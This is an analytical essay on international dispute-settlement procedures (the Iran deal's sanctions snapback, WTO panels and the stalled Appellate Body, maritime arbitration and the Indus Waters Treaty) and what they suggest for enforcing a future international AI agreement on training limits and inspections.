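In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back. The negotiators therefore designed a procedure in which the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which has the deal attached, sets out the steps:

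| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A Joint Commission of all the participants tries to resolve the complaint | 15 days, unless all agree to extend |
| Foreign ministers try, if a participant asks them to | 15 days, unless all agree to extend |
| A three-member advisory board gives a non-binding opinion, alongside the ministers' talks or in place of them | 15 days |
| The Joint Commission considers the opinion | 5 days |
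| The complaining participant may notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance" | None |
| The Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted | 30 days from the notification |

Each side in the dispute would appoint one member of the advisory board, and the third member would be independent. The whole process would take at most 65 days unless it was extended or the complaining government delayed it. If no Council member proposed a resolution within 10 days, the Council's president had to propose one, so members could not prevent the vote by refusing to do so. Any one of the United States, Britain or France could then restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution.

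The Iran nuclear deal had a separate rule for access to suspicious sites. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree within 14 days, the Joint Commission had seven more days to propose a solution, which needed the votes of five of its eight members. The five Western participants could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China. Iran then had three days to comply. The total of 24 days was acceptable because uranium leaves traces for years.

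France, Germany and Britain started the Iran nuclear deal's complaint procedure on 14 January 2020. By 4 February the participants had extended the talks indefinitely, according to Iran Watch. That August the United States, which had left the deal in 2018, tried on its own to restore UN sanctions, arguing that the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the attempt, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

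The three European governments notified the Council in August 2025, shortly before the procedure was due to expire. On 19 September, the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed, with nine members against and two abstaining, as Mishra (2025) reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal's timetable by six months failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The UN Secretariat considers that the sanctions returned on 27 September.

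The sanctions returned because the vote was on whether to continue relief. If restoring them had required a new resolution, the nine members who opposed further relief would have been just enough to pass it, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

Russia and China called the result invalid. Russia's representative said the three European governments were "chronic violators" of the deal and had no grounds to use the procedure, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal. Both also argued that the Europeans had not completed the earlier steps. Britain replied that the resolution required only that a participant give notification of what it believed was significant non-performance.

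Britain has the better argument about the resolution, which sets no other condition for the vote. But the deal required the notification to describe the complaining state's good-faith efforts to exhaust the earlier steps. Whether talks that the participants had extended indefinitely in 2020 met that requirement is debatable, and no court or other neutral body was assigned to decide.

In June 2026 the permanent members were still arguing about whether the sanctions were in force. Russia and China maintained that the Council had finished with the matter, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, and the sanctions committee could not work normally. Because of the reversed vote, Russia and China could not block the sanctions, but they could still ignore them.

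### Voting on AI inspections

An AI agreement could allow inspections unless its governing council blocks them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, or it could require the council to approve them first. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, requires approval by 30 of 51 votes. The MIRI draft borrows from the chemical convention but also requires approval, which both the United States and China must give.

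Suppose that six members of a fifteen-member council want to inspect B's data centre, five do not, and four abstain because they buy their chips from B. If an inspection needs a majority of all members, it fails by two votes. If blocking it takes a three-quarters majority, or 12 votes, it goes ahead because only five members oppose it. Members who abstain to avoid offending anyone therefore help B under the first rule and A under the second.

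Requiring approval makes it likelier that a real violation will go undetected. Letting inspections proceed by default makes needless ones likelier, including some that a government requests to harass a rival or learn its secrets. Which error matters more depends on their costs. If a needless inspection costs $C$ and a missed violation costs $L$, an inspection is worthwhile when the probability of a violation, $p$, satisfies

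$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If missing a violation is 49 times as bad as a needless inspection, the council should inspect whenever the probability of a violation exceeds 2%. Few governments would publicly vote for an inspection on such a slight suspicion, which is a good reason to make inspections the default. An annual limit on requests and a penalty for abuse would reduce needless inspections.

The council should be far more certain before it imposes penalties than before it orders an inspection, because sanctions on an innocent country do much more harm than a needless inspection, and a military strike does more still. The chemical convention reflects this by making it hard to stop an inspection but also hard to obtain a finding. The Iran deal made sanctions the default, so a veto could not block them, but this also let one government restore them on its own judgement that Iran had broken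 the deal.

Reversing the vote would make the most difference in the MIRI draft's two-member council. If an inspection went ahead unless both powers voted to stop it, the United States and China could each get one in the other country. Both might refuse to accept inspections they could not veto. They could also still dispute whether a request was valid, as the Security Council's members did over Iran, so the agreement would need to name someone outside the two governments to decide that within hours.

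## Decision by trade panels: the WTO record

The WTO, which heard the hormones disputes, also uses a reversed vote to set up panels and accept their reports. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), governments had to agree unanimously to both steps, so an accused government could stop a case or block a ruling against it. When the WTO replaced that system in 1995, both steps became automatic unless every member objected, including the government that brought the case. WITA's *WTO Dispute Settlement* (2026), slides from a Washington trade association, describes this as a move from consensus to reverse consensus.

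WTO members brought 488 disputes in the first twenty years, far more than ICAO's council has received in eighty.

### The steps of a case

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* binds every member and sets a deadline for almost every step:

1. A government asks another for consultations. If they fail to settle the dispute within 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases, it can request a panel.
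2. The Dispute Settlement Body, in which every member has a seat, considers the request. The accused government can block it once. At the next meeting the panel goes ahead unless all the members present oppose it.
3. The WTO's staff propose three panellists, who normally cannot be citizens of the countries in dispute. If the parties haven't agreed on them within 20 days, either can have the Director-General choose.
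4. The panel reads written arguments, holds two hearings and shows the parties a draft. It should finish within six months, or three in urgent cases. Members should receive the report no more than nine months after they set up the panel.
5. The members adopt the report within 60 days, which makes it binding, unless they all reject it or a party appeals.
6. Three of the seven judges on the Appellate Body hear any appeal, on questions of law only. They should take 60 days and never more than 90.
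7. The losing government gets a reasonable time to comply. If the parties can't agree how long that is, an arbitrator decides, and should not normally allow more than 15 months.
8. If the government still has not complied and the parties cannot agree on compensation, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. An arbitrator settles any argument about the amount.

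Brazil has reached the second step in a WTO case against the United States over extra duties of 25% and 12.5% on some Brazilian goods. It first asked for a panel on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), and the United States objected. Correio Braziliense's *Tarifaço de Trump* (2026) reports that Brazil can ask again on 17 December. The United States could not block the panel by objecting a second time.

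Unlike members of the ICAO Council, panellists serve as individuals, and the rules forbid governments to instruct them.

In practice, disputes can take longer than the deadlines suggest. A case about American duties on South Korean washing machines took more than four years from the request for consultations to the end of the compliance period, according to *Trade justice delayed trade justice denied*, a paper from the Cato Institute, an American free-market think tank.

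| Stage | Treaty limit | Typical time | Washing machines case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 9 months | About 14 months | 779 days, or nearly 26 months |
| Appeal | 90 days | Up to 3 months, except in very busy periods | 141 days |
| Time to comply | 15 months, as a guideline | No average available | 15 months |

A panel that misses its deadline only has to explain the delay. The usual explanation in 2015 was a shortage of staff. According to *Busier than ever* (2018), six panels in a row told the parties that they could not start on time because the WTO's secretariat lacked experienced lawyers. A tribunal for AI disputes would also need engineers and would have to compete with AI laboratories for them.

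### How the appeals stage stopped

The reverse consensus rule covers panels and reports, but appointing a judge to the Appellate Body still takes ordinary consensus, so any member government can block it. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for a South Korean judge whose rulings it had criticised. The Trump administration blocked every appointment from 2017, and the Biden administration continued the policy. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving one judge when each appeal needs three. The United States blocked the selection process for the 100th time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

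With no judges to hear appeals, a government that loses a case can also block the panel's ruling. Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so once the government appeals, the case stops with no binding ruling and no permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the WTO's legal affairs director had counted 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the past year.

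Both Republican and Democratic administrations in the United States have said that the judges broke the treaty first. Under the treaty, an appeal may "in no case" take more than 90 days, but the judges often took longer without asking the parties to the dispute. The treaty also limits the judges to questions of law, but they sometimes reconsidered what a country's domestic law meant, which the United States regards as a question of fact. Some judges stayed on to finish cases after their terms had ended, under a rule the judges had written. The judges also expected panels to follow their earlier rulings, although the treaty leaves authoritative interpretation to the WTO's members.

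The disagreement with the most money at stake was about "zeroing", a way of calculating whether a foreign company is dumping, or selling abroad too cheaply. Suppose the fair price of a washing machine is \$500, and a company sells one for \$450 and another for \$550, so that its average price is fair. American officials would have counted the first sale as \$50 of dumping and the second as zero, producing a dumping margin of 5% on \$1,000 of sales. The WTO's anti-dumping agreement does not mention zeroing, and it requires panels to accept a government's reading if it is one of several the text permits. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The United States argues that it never agreed to such a ban and that the judges invented it.

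Under the WTO's reverse consensus rule, member governments can reject a ruling only if all of them agree, including the winner of the case. A government that believed the judges were adding to its obligations therefore had few ways to stop them apart from refusing to appoint new ones.

The text clearly supports the complaint about deadlines, and the complaint about zeroing is at least arguable. The blockade is harder to defend because it took appeals away from every member and lets the United States escape rulings that have nothing to do with zeroing. According to Mail & Guardian, the United States has also filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, so it evidently found the system useful.

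An AI agreement would probably face the same quarrel. Sooner or later a tribunal would have to decide whether post-training counts towards the main limit, and the losing government would say that the judges had written a new rule. Drafters could let a large majority of members overrule an interpretation for future cases without changing the result of the case already decided. They should also prevent any single government from leaving the tribunal without judges, for instance by letting judges stay in office until they are replaced.

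### The interim arrangement

In 2020 a group including the European Union, China and Brazil set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members agree to take appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators instead of the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear them. They do this under an article of the existing treaty that allows arbitration by agreement. By March 2026 the MPIA included 61 of the WTO's 166 members and had resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The United States has not joined.

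In one of the two appeals, the European Union had complained about Chinese court orders that stopped owners of technology patents from suing in other countries. China had consented in advance to the arbitrators' jurisdiction, and in July 2025 they ruled for the EU on the main points. China has therefore accepted compulsory adjudication of commercial disputes, in a system from which its exporters gain a great deal, even though it rejected the South China Sea award.

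The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) quotes the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calling it a "myth" that the system does not function. Some evidence supports her. According to EIN Presswire's text, over two years members brought 22 new cases, adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and settled eight other disputes themselves. But governments use the system much less than they used to. They brought 488 disputes in the first twenty years, or about 24 a year. The Jakarta Post reports 55 since the paralysis began, or about eight a year. The lack of a working appeals body is probably not the only cause, since several large economies have lost interest in trade rules generally.

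Repair of the WTO's dispute settlement system looks distant. Members missed their 2024 deadline for reforming it, and Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds no reported progress since December 2024. In October 2026, the wider reform talks had four tracks, none of them about dispute settlement: decision-making, foundational issues, development and fair competition (WTO, 2026). The WTO's General Council met that month but decided nothing on reform, according to McLoone's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (2026).

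### AI cases without an AI treaty

Trade panels could still be the first international judges to rule on AI, because any WTO member can challenge another's trade restrictions, whatever the reason for them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would rely largely on such restrictions. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, after checking that each had adopted its safety standards and could enforce them. The standards might require a licence to train a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP or to run a data centre with more than 1,000 specialised chips. Participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

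In a stronger version, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to change the rules, which takes political effort.

Suppose the organisation refuses to certify B because its regulator let the laboratory exceed the limit without a licence, and A then bans the affected imports. B could bring a WTO case against A. The panel would not rule on whether B's laboratory was dangerous or had broken a promise. It would ask whether A's ban was a lawful restriction on trade. Members may restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. To judge necessity, a panel weighs:

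- how important the protected interest is;
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it;
- how severely the measure restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

Trager and colleagues expect import and export controls to survive a WTO challenge if they are effective and follow an agreed international standard, because public safety carries so much weight. How far trade rules written in the 1990s apply to AI is debatable, but the Appellate Body has been willing to interpret them broadly. In 2009 it held that a Chinese commitment on distributing sound recordings also covered distribution over the internet.

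An older case about shrimp supports the proposal but also shows where it could fail. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way it was applied, because American officials had insisted that other countries adopt essentially the American programme and had refused certification without a hearing, written reasons or any appeal. The United States loosened the test and improved the procedure, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. An AI certifier would have to give B a fair hearing before rejecting it, so the proposal needs its own dispute procedure even if WTO panels back it.

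Trade law favours national rules that follow international standards. But in a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body held that standards set by a body that admitted new members only by invitation were not international. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of aligned states could start the organisation and let others in later. If the group admitted new members only by invitation, its members' rules would lose this legal advantage in disputes with excluded countries. The members could ask the WTO for a waiver, as governments did in 2003 for their restrictions on trade in conflict diamonds, but an excluded country with a vote would oppose it.

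WTO rules generally prohibit export bans as well as import bans, and countries have already used them to challenge controls on chips and chipmaking materials. China filed a complaint in December 2022 against American controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The United States replied that these were matters of national security that the WTO could not review, and China does not appear to have asked for a panel. South Korea obtained a panel in 2020 in a dispute over Japanese controls on three chemicals used in chipmaking, but dropped the case in 2023 when relations improved.

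Governments sometimes obey rulings on technology inputs. In 2014, China lost a case about its limits on exports of rare earths, which are metals used in many electronic products. It abolished the export quotas the following year.

### The security exception

A government that restricts trade in chips will nearly always cite national security. The GATT allows a member to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and military supplies, or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

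The United States holds that the words "which it considers" make each government the only judge of its own case. Three trade specialists have no intelligence service and no responsibility for national defence, and the governments of 1947 seem unlikely to have given such panels the last word on the subject. An injured member still has a remedy under the American reading. It can complain that a lawful measure has deprived it of expected benefits. The panel may then recommend a mutually satisfactory adjustment, such as compensation, but the other government may keep the measure and the panel does not have to judge its security policy.

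The first panel to rule on the question rejected this view. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), Ukraine challenged Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia on their way to Central Asia. The panel divided the exception into parts:

1. Whether a war or emergency exists is a question of fact, which the panel decides. An emergency can be an armed conflict, a latent one, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.
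2. The government chooses its essential security interests, but must do so in good faith and explain them. It has to explain more when the situation looks less like war.
3. The measures must have at least a plausible connection with those interests.
4. The government alone decides whether the measures are necessary.

Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency. The United States had argued that panels could not review the plea at all, and it objected to the panel's reasoning.

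The United States then lost under the same approach. In 2018 it had imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that cheap imports were weakening industries on which its security depended. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained. In December 2022 the panels found that a worldwide surplus of steel and aluminium was not an emergency in international relations. The American government said it would not remove the tariffs because of the rulings, and the next month it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

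If the American reading of the security exception were right, a government could escape almost any trade obligation by calling a measure a matter of security. Tariffs on Norwegian steel are a fair example. The panels take a more sensible approach, similar to review for reasonableness. They check whether the conditions for the exception exist and leave most of the judgement to the government.

The WTO's security exception fits AI safety rather badly. A ban on selling chips to a hostile power would probably qualify, either because of the tension or because an army could use the chips. A ban on selling them to a friendly country with careless laboratories might not, although an accident there could be just as dangerous. A government would do better to defend that ban under the exception for life and health, where it would have to prove that the ban is necessary. An AI agreement with its own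 security exception should not copy the words "which it considers" unless it adds a test that a tribunal can apply, because every frontier laboratory has some connection with national security.

### What an AI agreement could copy

Automatic panels are the WTO feature most worth copying. Under reverse consensus, neither A nor B could prevent a hearing, and B could not block the result by winning over a few allies on a council. The WTO's experience shows that every later step must be automatic too. For example, a panel's report could become final if no appeal judges have ruled within 90 days, so that a government would gain nothing by keeping the appeal seats empty. It is unclear whether the United States would sign such an agreement, given how it has treated a WTO appeals court that dealt mostly with tariffs.

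WTO members also promise not to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules, and not to retaliate until the procedure has run its course. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* takes nearly the opposite approach and lets a state act on its own view of the evidence. The promise is easier to keep in trade, where a few years' delay costs money. Few governments would wait that long if they believed a rival was training a dangerous model, so an AI version would need much faster panels.

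The WTO's third-party rights would transfer well to an AI agreement. Any WTO member with a substantial interest in a case can make written submissions and speak at a hearing. Every member of an AI agreement would have such an interest, because a ruling on how to count FLOP would affect them all.

But third parties also receive the disputing governments' first written arguments, which in an AI case might describe a model's design. WTO members must keep confidential whatever another government marks as confidential, though a party may have to supply a summary that others can publish. In the long dispute over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus, panels went further and let only approved people see the most sensitive commercial data, under strict rules on where they could read it and what they could take away. B's laboratory could show its training logs under similar rules. Its model's parameters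 would need stronger protection, since they would be worth far more to a thief than an aircraft maker's price forecasts.

Retaliation is the part of the WTO system that depends on trade. If country B illegally shuts out \$100 million of country A's exports a year, A can shut out \$100 million of B's. The punishment matches the injury, and exporters in B who lose sales will press their government to comply. A forbidden training run creates a risk for every country, and nobody can express that risk as an annual sum. If A responded in kind by training a forbidden model, the danger would grow.

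A could retaliate in another field by cutting off chips or raising tariffs, as WTO rules allow when retaliation in the same sector would not work. This favours large economies. Antigua and Barbuda won a case over American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 an arbitrator allowed it to suspend \$21 million a year in obligations to protect American intellectual property. It does not appear to have used that right, and the restrictions remained. The United States and the European Union, by contrast, each imposed tariffs on billions of dollars of the other's goods over aircraft subsidies, and in 2021 they agreed to suspend the tariffs.

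WTO retaliation also doesn't compensate for harm done before the compliance deadline. Its purpose is to make a government withdraw a measure. Under an AI agreement with the same remedy, a laboratory that finished a forbidden training run would keep what it had learned even if its government later deleted the model.

Trager and colleagues' proposal for conditional market access avoids the problem of equivalence, because an uncertified country loses the trade until it meets the standard, whatever the size of the breach. That would be a serious threat to most countries, but a much weaker one to the United States or China, which have huge markets of their own and whose trading partners would suffer heavily if they enforced the ban.

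## IMO rules, arbitration and neutral experts

The three specialists on a WTO panel answer every legal, trade and scientific question in a case themselves. Some treaties on shipping, the sea and rivers divide the work, and a few let engineers give binding answers. If that worked for AI, an engineer could decide how fast B's chips ran, and lawyers could decide whether post-training counts towards the limit.

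### The largest ship-owning nations

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, writes the safety and pollution rules for merchant ships. Its founding treaty, the *Convention on the International Maritime Organization* (1948), refers disputes about its meaning to an Assembly of all members, unless the parties agree on another method. If that does not settle a legal question, the organization asks the ICJ for an advisory opinion, which carries authority but is not formally binding.

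The members needed the help of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) at their first session. The treaty provided for a Maritime Safety Committee of 14 states, at least eight of which "shall be the largest ship-owning nations". In January 1959 the Assembly elected neither Liberia nor Panama, although both were among the eight members with the most registered tonnage, according to the ICJ's *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization*. France and West Germany, which had smaller registered fleets, got seats in the group of eight instead.

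Several European governments defended the result. They pointed out that foreigners owned most of the ships under the Liberian and Panamanian flags and had registered them there to avoid taxes and regulation. They took "ship-owning nation" to mean one whose own people owned ships. They also argued that an election implies a choice, so the Assembly could consider how much a country really cared about safety at sea.

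The International Court of Justice disagreed by nine votes to five. It held that the phrase set an objective test that left no room for discretion, and that the right measure was registered gross tonnage, according to the opinion's headnote. Anyone could look up registered tonnage, and the treaty already relied on it elsewhere, whereas tracing a ship's real owners could mean following a chain of companies through several countries. The court's president, Helge Klaestad, dissented. He thought a country had to meet two separate conditions, a large fleet and an important interest in maritime safety.

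The Assembly accepted the opinion and in 1961 elected a new committee that included Liberia and Panama. A 1965 amendment, reproduced in the Marine Mammal Commission's collection of treaties, then enlarged the committee and gave the Assembly back some discretion by letting it choose eight members from among the ten largest ship-owning states.

Nobody in this dispute questioned the tonnage figures. The disagreement was over what the treaty required people to measure, which a naval architect could not have settled. An AI agreement might have the same problem if it reserved council seats for the states with the most computing power. American companies own large data centres abroad, so the ranking would depend on whether chips were counted by the owner's country or by the country where they were installed. The ICJ's reasoning would favour location, which is easier to check, even though ownership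 may be a better guide to who controls the chips.

### Arbitration that nobody requests

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has a much stronger dispute clause than the IMO's founding treaty. Article 10, which South Africa's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* reproduces, lets any party take a dispute to arbitration if negotiation fails and the parties do not agree on another way to settle it. Under *Protocol II, Arbitration To The International Convention For The Prevention Of Pollution*, a single government's request is enough to set up the tribunal. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a chair. If a government refuses to cooperate, the IMO's Secretary-General makes the missing appointments.

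The clause is close to ideal for State A, but no government appears to have used it. Governments have an easier way to deal with pollution, because a suspect ship eventually enters a port. Inspectors there can examine it, detain it and hand the crew over for prosecution. American prosecutors have brought many such cases, often for showing inspectors a false record of how the ship disposed of its oil. They can prove in an American court that the record was false, even if the ship discharged the oil far from American waters.

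A government has no similar power over a training run in another country. A's inspectors may never get access to a model trained in B, although A could ban its sale. Disputes about AI would therefore be more likely to reach arbitration than disputes about oil.

Some governments have tried to weaken the clause. Algeria declared that arbitration under the article requires the prior agreement of all parties to the dispute, according to the legal database i-law. That would make arbitration voluntary. Argentina reserved its position on certain disputes about the rights of coastal states.

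### A menu of courts

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state choose in advance among four forums: a specialised tribunal in Hamburg, the ICJ, ordinary arbitration and "special arbitration". A dispute goes to the forum both sides have chosen. If their choices differ, or if either state never chose, it goes to ordinary arbitration, so a disagreement about the forum can't prevent a case.

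Special arbitration, under the convention's Annex VIII, is the option closest to a tribunal of technical experts. It covers fisheries, the marine environment, marine research and navigation, including pollution from ships. International bodies keep lists of experts in each field, and the IMO keeps the one for navigation. The two sides choose a five-member panel much as they would for a fact-finding inquiry under the convention, but in special arbitration the panel decides the whole case, including its legal questions.

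No case has gone to special arbitration. Only about a dozen states have chosen it, and both sides to a dispute must have done so. The 1958 convention on fishing provided for five-member commissions that could make binding decisions, but states never used those either, as Oellers-Frahm (1995) notes. Drafters therefore have little evidence that governments would welcome tribunals of experts.

Russia did once ask for special arbitration, as the accused party. In 2016 Ukraine began an ordinary arbitration over Russia's conduct in the waters around Crimea. Both countries had chosen special arbitration for its four subjects, and Russia argued that Ukraine's claims about fishing, the environment and navigation belonged there. The tribunal rejected that argument in 2020. If it had agreed, Ukraine would have had to take parts of the dispute to specialist panels, each hearing only a piece of it. B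 might well make a similar request if A complained about a training run, a weak evaluation and a deleted log at the same time.

States can also exclude disputes about military activities, as China did before the Philippines sued it. The tribunal decides whether an activity was military, but military activity is hard to distinguish from law enforcement. In November 2018 Russian coast guard vessels fired on three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait and seized them. Ukraine asked the Hamburg tribunal for an urgent order, and in 2019 the tribunal provisionally treated the seizure as law enforcement and ordered Russia to release the ships and their crews. In 2022 the arbitrators hearing the full case found that at least part of the incident had been military and was outside their jurisdiction.

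The distinction would be even harder to apply to AI, because one training run can produce a model that both a hospital and an air force use. If drafters included a military exception, they could narrow it by requiring each state to list its exempt data centres in advance and by capping the number of chips in them.

### How the Indus treaty divides disputes

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 has the most elaborate system for sorting disputes by type. India, Pakistan and the World Bank signed it to divide six rivers. India received the three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones, which flow through Indian-controlled territory first. India may build hydroelectric dams on the western rivers, but the treaty restricts their design because a dam that could hold back a lot of water would let India dry out or flood Pakistani farms.

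The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to the Competence of the Neutral Expert* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Each country appoints a commissioner, ordinarily a senior engineer. The two of them form the Permanent Indus Commission, which examines every question and tries to settle it.
2. If they fail, either commissioner can send the question to a neutral expert if he thinks it is one of the 23 questions on a list in the treaty. The expert must be a highly qualified engineer. If the governments cannot agree on one within a month or on anyone else to make the choice, the World Bank appoints one.
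3. If the commissioners disagree about whether the question is on the list, the expert decides.
4. Questions that are not on the list become "disputes". The governments try to negotiate, and if that fails or one side stalls, either can demand a court of arbitration.

The expert's decision is final and binds any later court of arbitration, but only on the particular matter, such as the height of one dam. The expert cannot deal with compensation unless both countries agree.

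The court of arbitration also includes engineers. Pakistan and India may each appoint two of its seven members, and outsiders choose the other three. In 2022 those outsiders were the president of the World Bank, the president of Imperial College London and the Chief Justice of the United States.

### Baglihar

Pakistan was the first to use the neutral expert procedure, in 2005, when it objected to the Baglihar dam that India was building on the Chenab. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, who gave his decision in February 2007, about two years after Pakistan's request. He ruled on the dam's freeboard, the height of the wall above the surface of the reservoir (Sanan 2025, *The Indus Waters Treaty*), and on several other features.

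| Feature | India's design | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gates on the spillway, which releases floodwater | Included | Allowed, because the site needed them |
| Freeboard | 4.5 m | 3 m |
| Pondage, the water stored to meet daily and weekly peaks in demand | 37.5 million m³ | 32.56 million m³ |
| Intakes for the turbines | 818 m above sea level | 821 m |

A consultant might make changes like these to a client's drawings. India had to alter the dam but could keep building it. Both governments claimed success, and neither had to admit bad faith. A dispute over chip utilisation might end as quietly if an engineer concluded that B's figure should be 37% rather than 30%.

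But Lafitte also settled a question of interpretation. He read the 1960 treaty in light of modern dam engineering and accepted outlets low in the wall, through which India could flush out sediment by lowering the reservoir. Pakistan objected that the treaty had restricted such outlets so that India could not control the river. In 2013 a court of arbitration, ruling on another Indian dam, Kishenganga, read the treaty differently and prohibited India from flushing sediment in this way at future plants, except in an unforeseen emergency. It held that Lafitte's decision applied only to Baglihar.

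### Two bodies for two dams

The next case concerned the design of Kishenganga and a larger dam, Ratle. It showed that governments can disagree about whether a question is technical, and that their answers can change with their interests.

In 2009 Pakistan called the questions about Kishenganga's design "of a technical nature" and planned to send them to a neutral expert. In July 2015 it asked for a neutral expert to examine both dams. Seven months later it withdrew the request, saying that the issues were "substantially, if not predominantly, legal in nature". Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration in August 2016, and India asked for a neutral expert a few weeks later.

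The issues had not changed, since the commissioners had discussed the same legal points in 2014. Pakistan had probably noticed that it could win more from a court. An expert's decision would cover two dams, while a court's interpretation could influence every dam that India built on the western rivers. For the same reason, India had an interest in keeping the dispute with an expert.

The World Bank feared that acting on both requests would lead to contradictory rulings, so it paused the process in December 2016. The pause lasted almost six years, during which India finished building Kishenganga, according to Dawn's *Hague court rules against India in row over dams*. The bank appointed both the expert and the court's chairman on 13 October 2022. Its caution was understandable, but the delay favoured India, which could keep building.

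Each body decided that it could hear the case. India refused to take part in the arbitration and cited a clause under which the rules on arbitration do not apply to a question while an expert is dealing with it. According to Sanan, the court replied in July 2023 that the clause would have mattered only if an expert had been appointed first. India's argument had some basis, because the treaty is clearly meant to prevent two bodies from working on one question, but it doesn't provide for two requests that arrive within weeks of each other.

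Pakistan took part in both proceedings. It told the expert, the dam engineer Michel Lino, that he could answer only technical questions and that the questions before him were legal. Lino rejected this argument in January 2025. The treaty's list of questions an expert may decide does not contain the word "technical". It includes whether a dam meets the treaty's design rules, which require outlets to be consistent with "sound and economical design". Applying such words requires interpreting them, so an expert who had to hand over every question of interpretation would have almost nothing left to decide. Lino conceded that a court might be better suited to some of the points that arose.

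Lino's reasoning is convincing, but it leaves little separation between the roles of the two bodies. The court has tried to keep those roles distinct by interpreting the rules in general terms and leaving Lino to apply them to the two dams.

| Date | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2023 | Court | It can hear Pakistan's case |
| 7 January 2025 | Expert | He can hear India's case |
| 27 June 2025 | Court | India's suspension of the treaty does not end the case |
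| 8 August 2025 | Court | India must let the western rivers flow, and exceptions for hydropower are narrow |
| 15 May 2026 | Court | How India must calculate pondage |
| 31 August 2026 | Court | The treaty remains in force, and India must limit construction at Ratle |
| Expected July 2027 | Expert | Whether the two designs comply |

The August 2025 ruling went against India's preference for interpreting the design rules by engineering "best practices", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* (2025).

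The pondage ruling shows that calling a question "technical" does not stop a court from deciding it. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) describes maximum pondage as a "technical question", yet the court decided it while the engineer was still at work. Under the treaty, the maximum pondage is twice what a plant needs to produce its guaranteed power. India could therefore justify a bigger reservoir by assuming larger turbines or an unusual pattern of demand. The court required "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projections of both. The court presumes that a projection of demand complies if the plant supplies power at peak times and follows actual demand through the week. Otherwise, India must produce data to justify the projection.

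An AI agreement could treat utilisation the same way. Inspectors could presume a laboratory's estimate was correct if it matched the laboratory's earlier runs on the same chips, and ask for detailed logs only if it did not.

### India's suspension of the treaty

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of supporting terrorism, which Pakistan denied, and put the treaty "in abeyance". The two countries exchanged military strikes the following month. India also began work to increase reservoir capacity at two hydroelectric projects. *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes this work as India's first tangible move outside the agreement.

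The court ruled unanimously in August 2026 that neither country can suspend the treaty on its own. Daily Sabah's *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan* reports that the court found India's accusations, even if true, would not amount to a material breach, because the treaty does not deal with terrorism or the use of force. The court also rejected arguments based on population growth, demand for clean energy and climate change.

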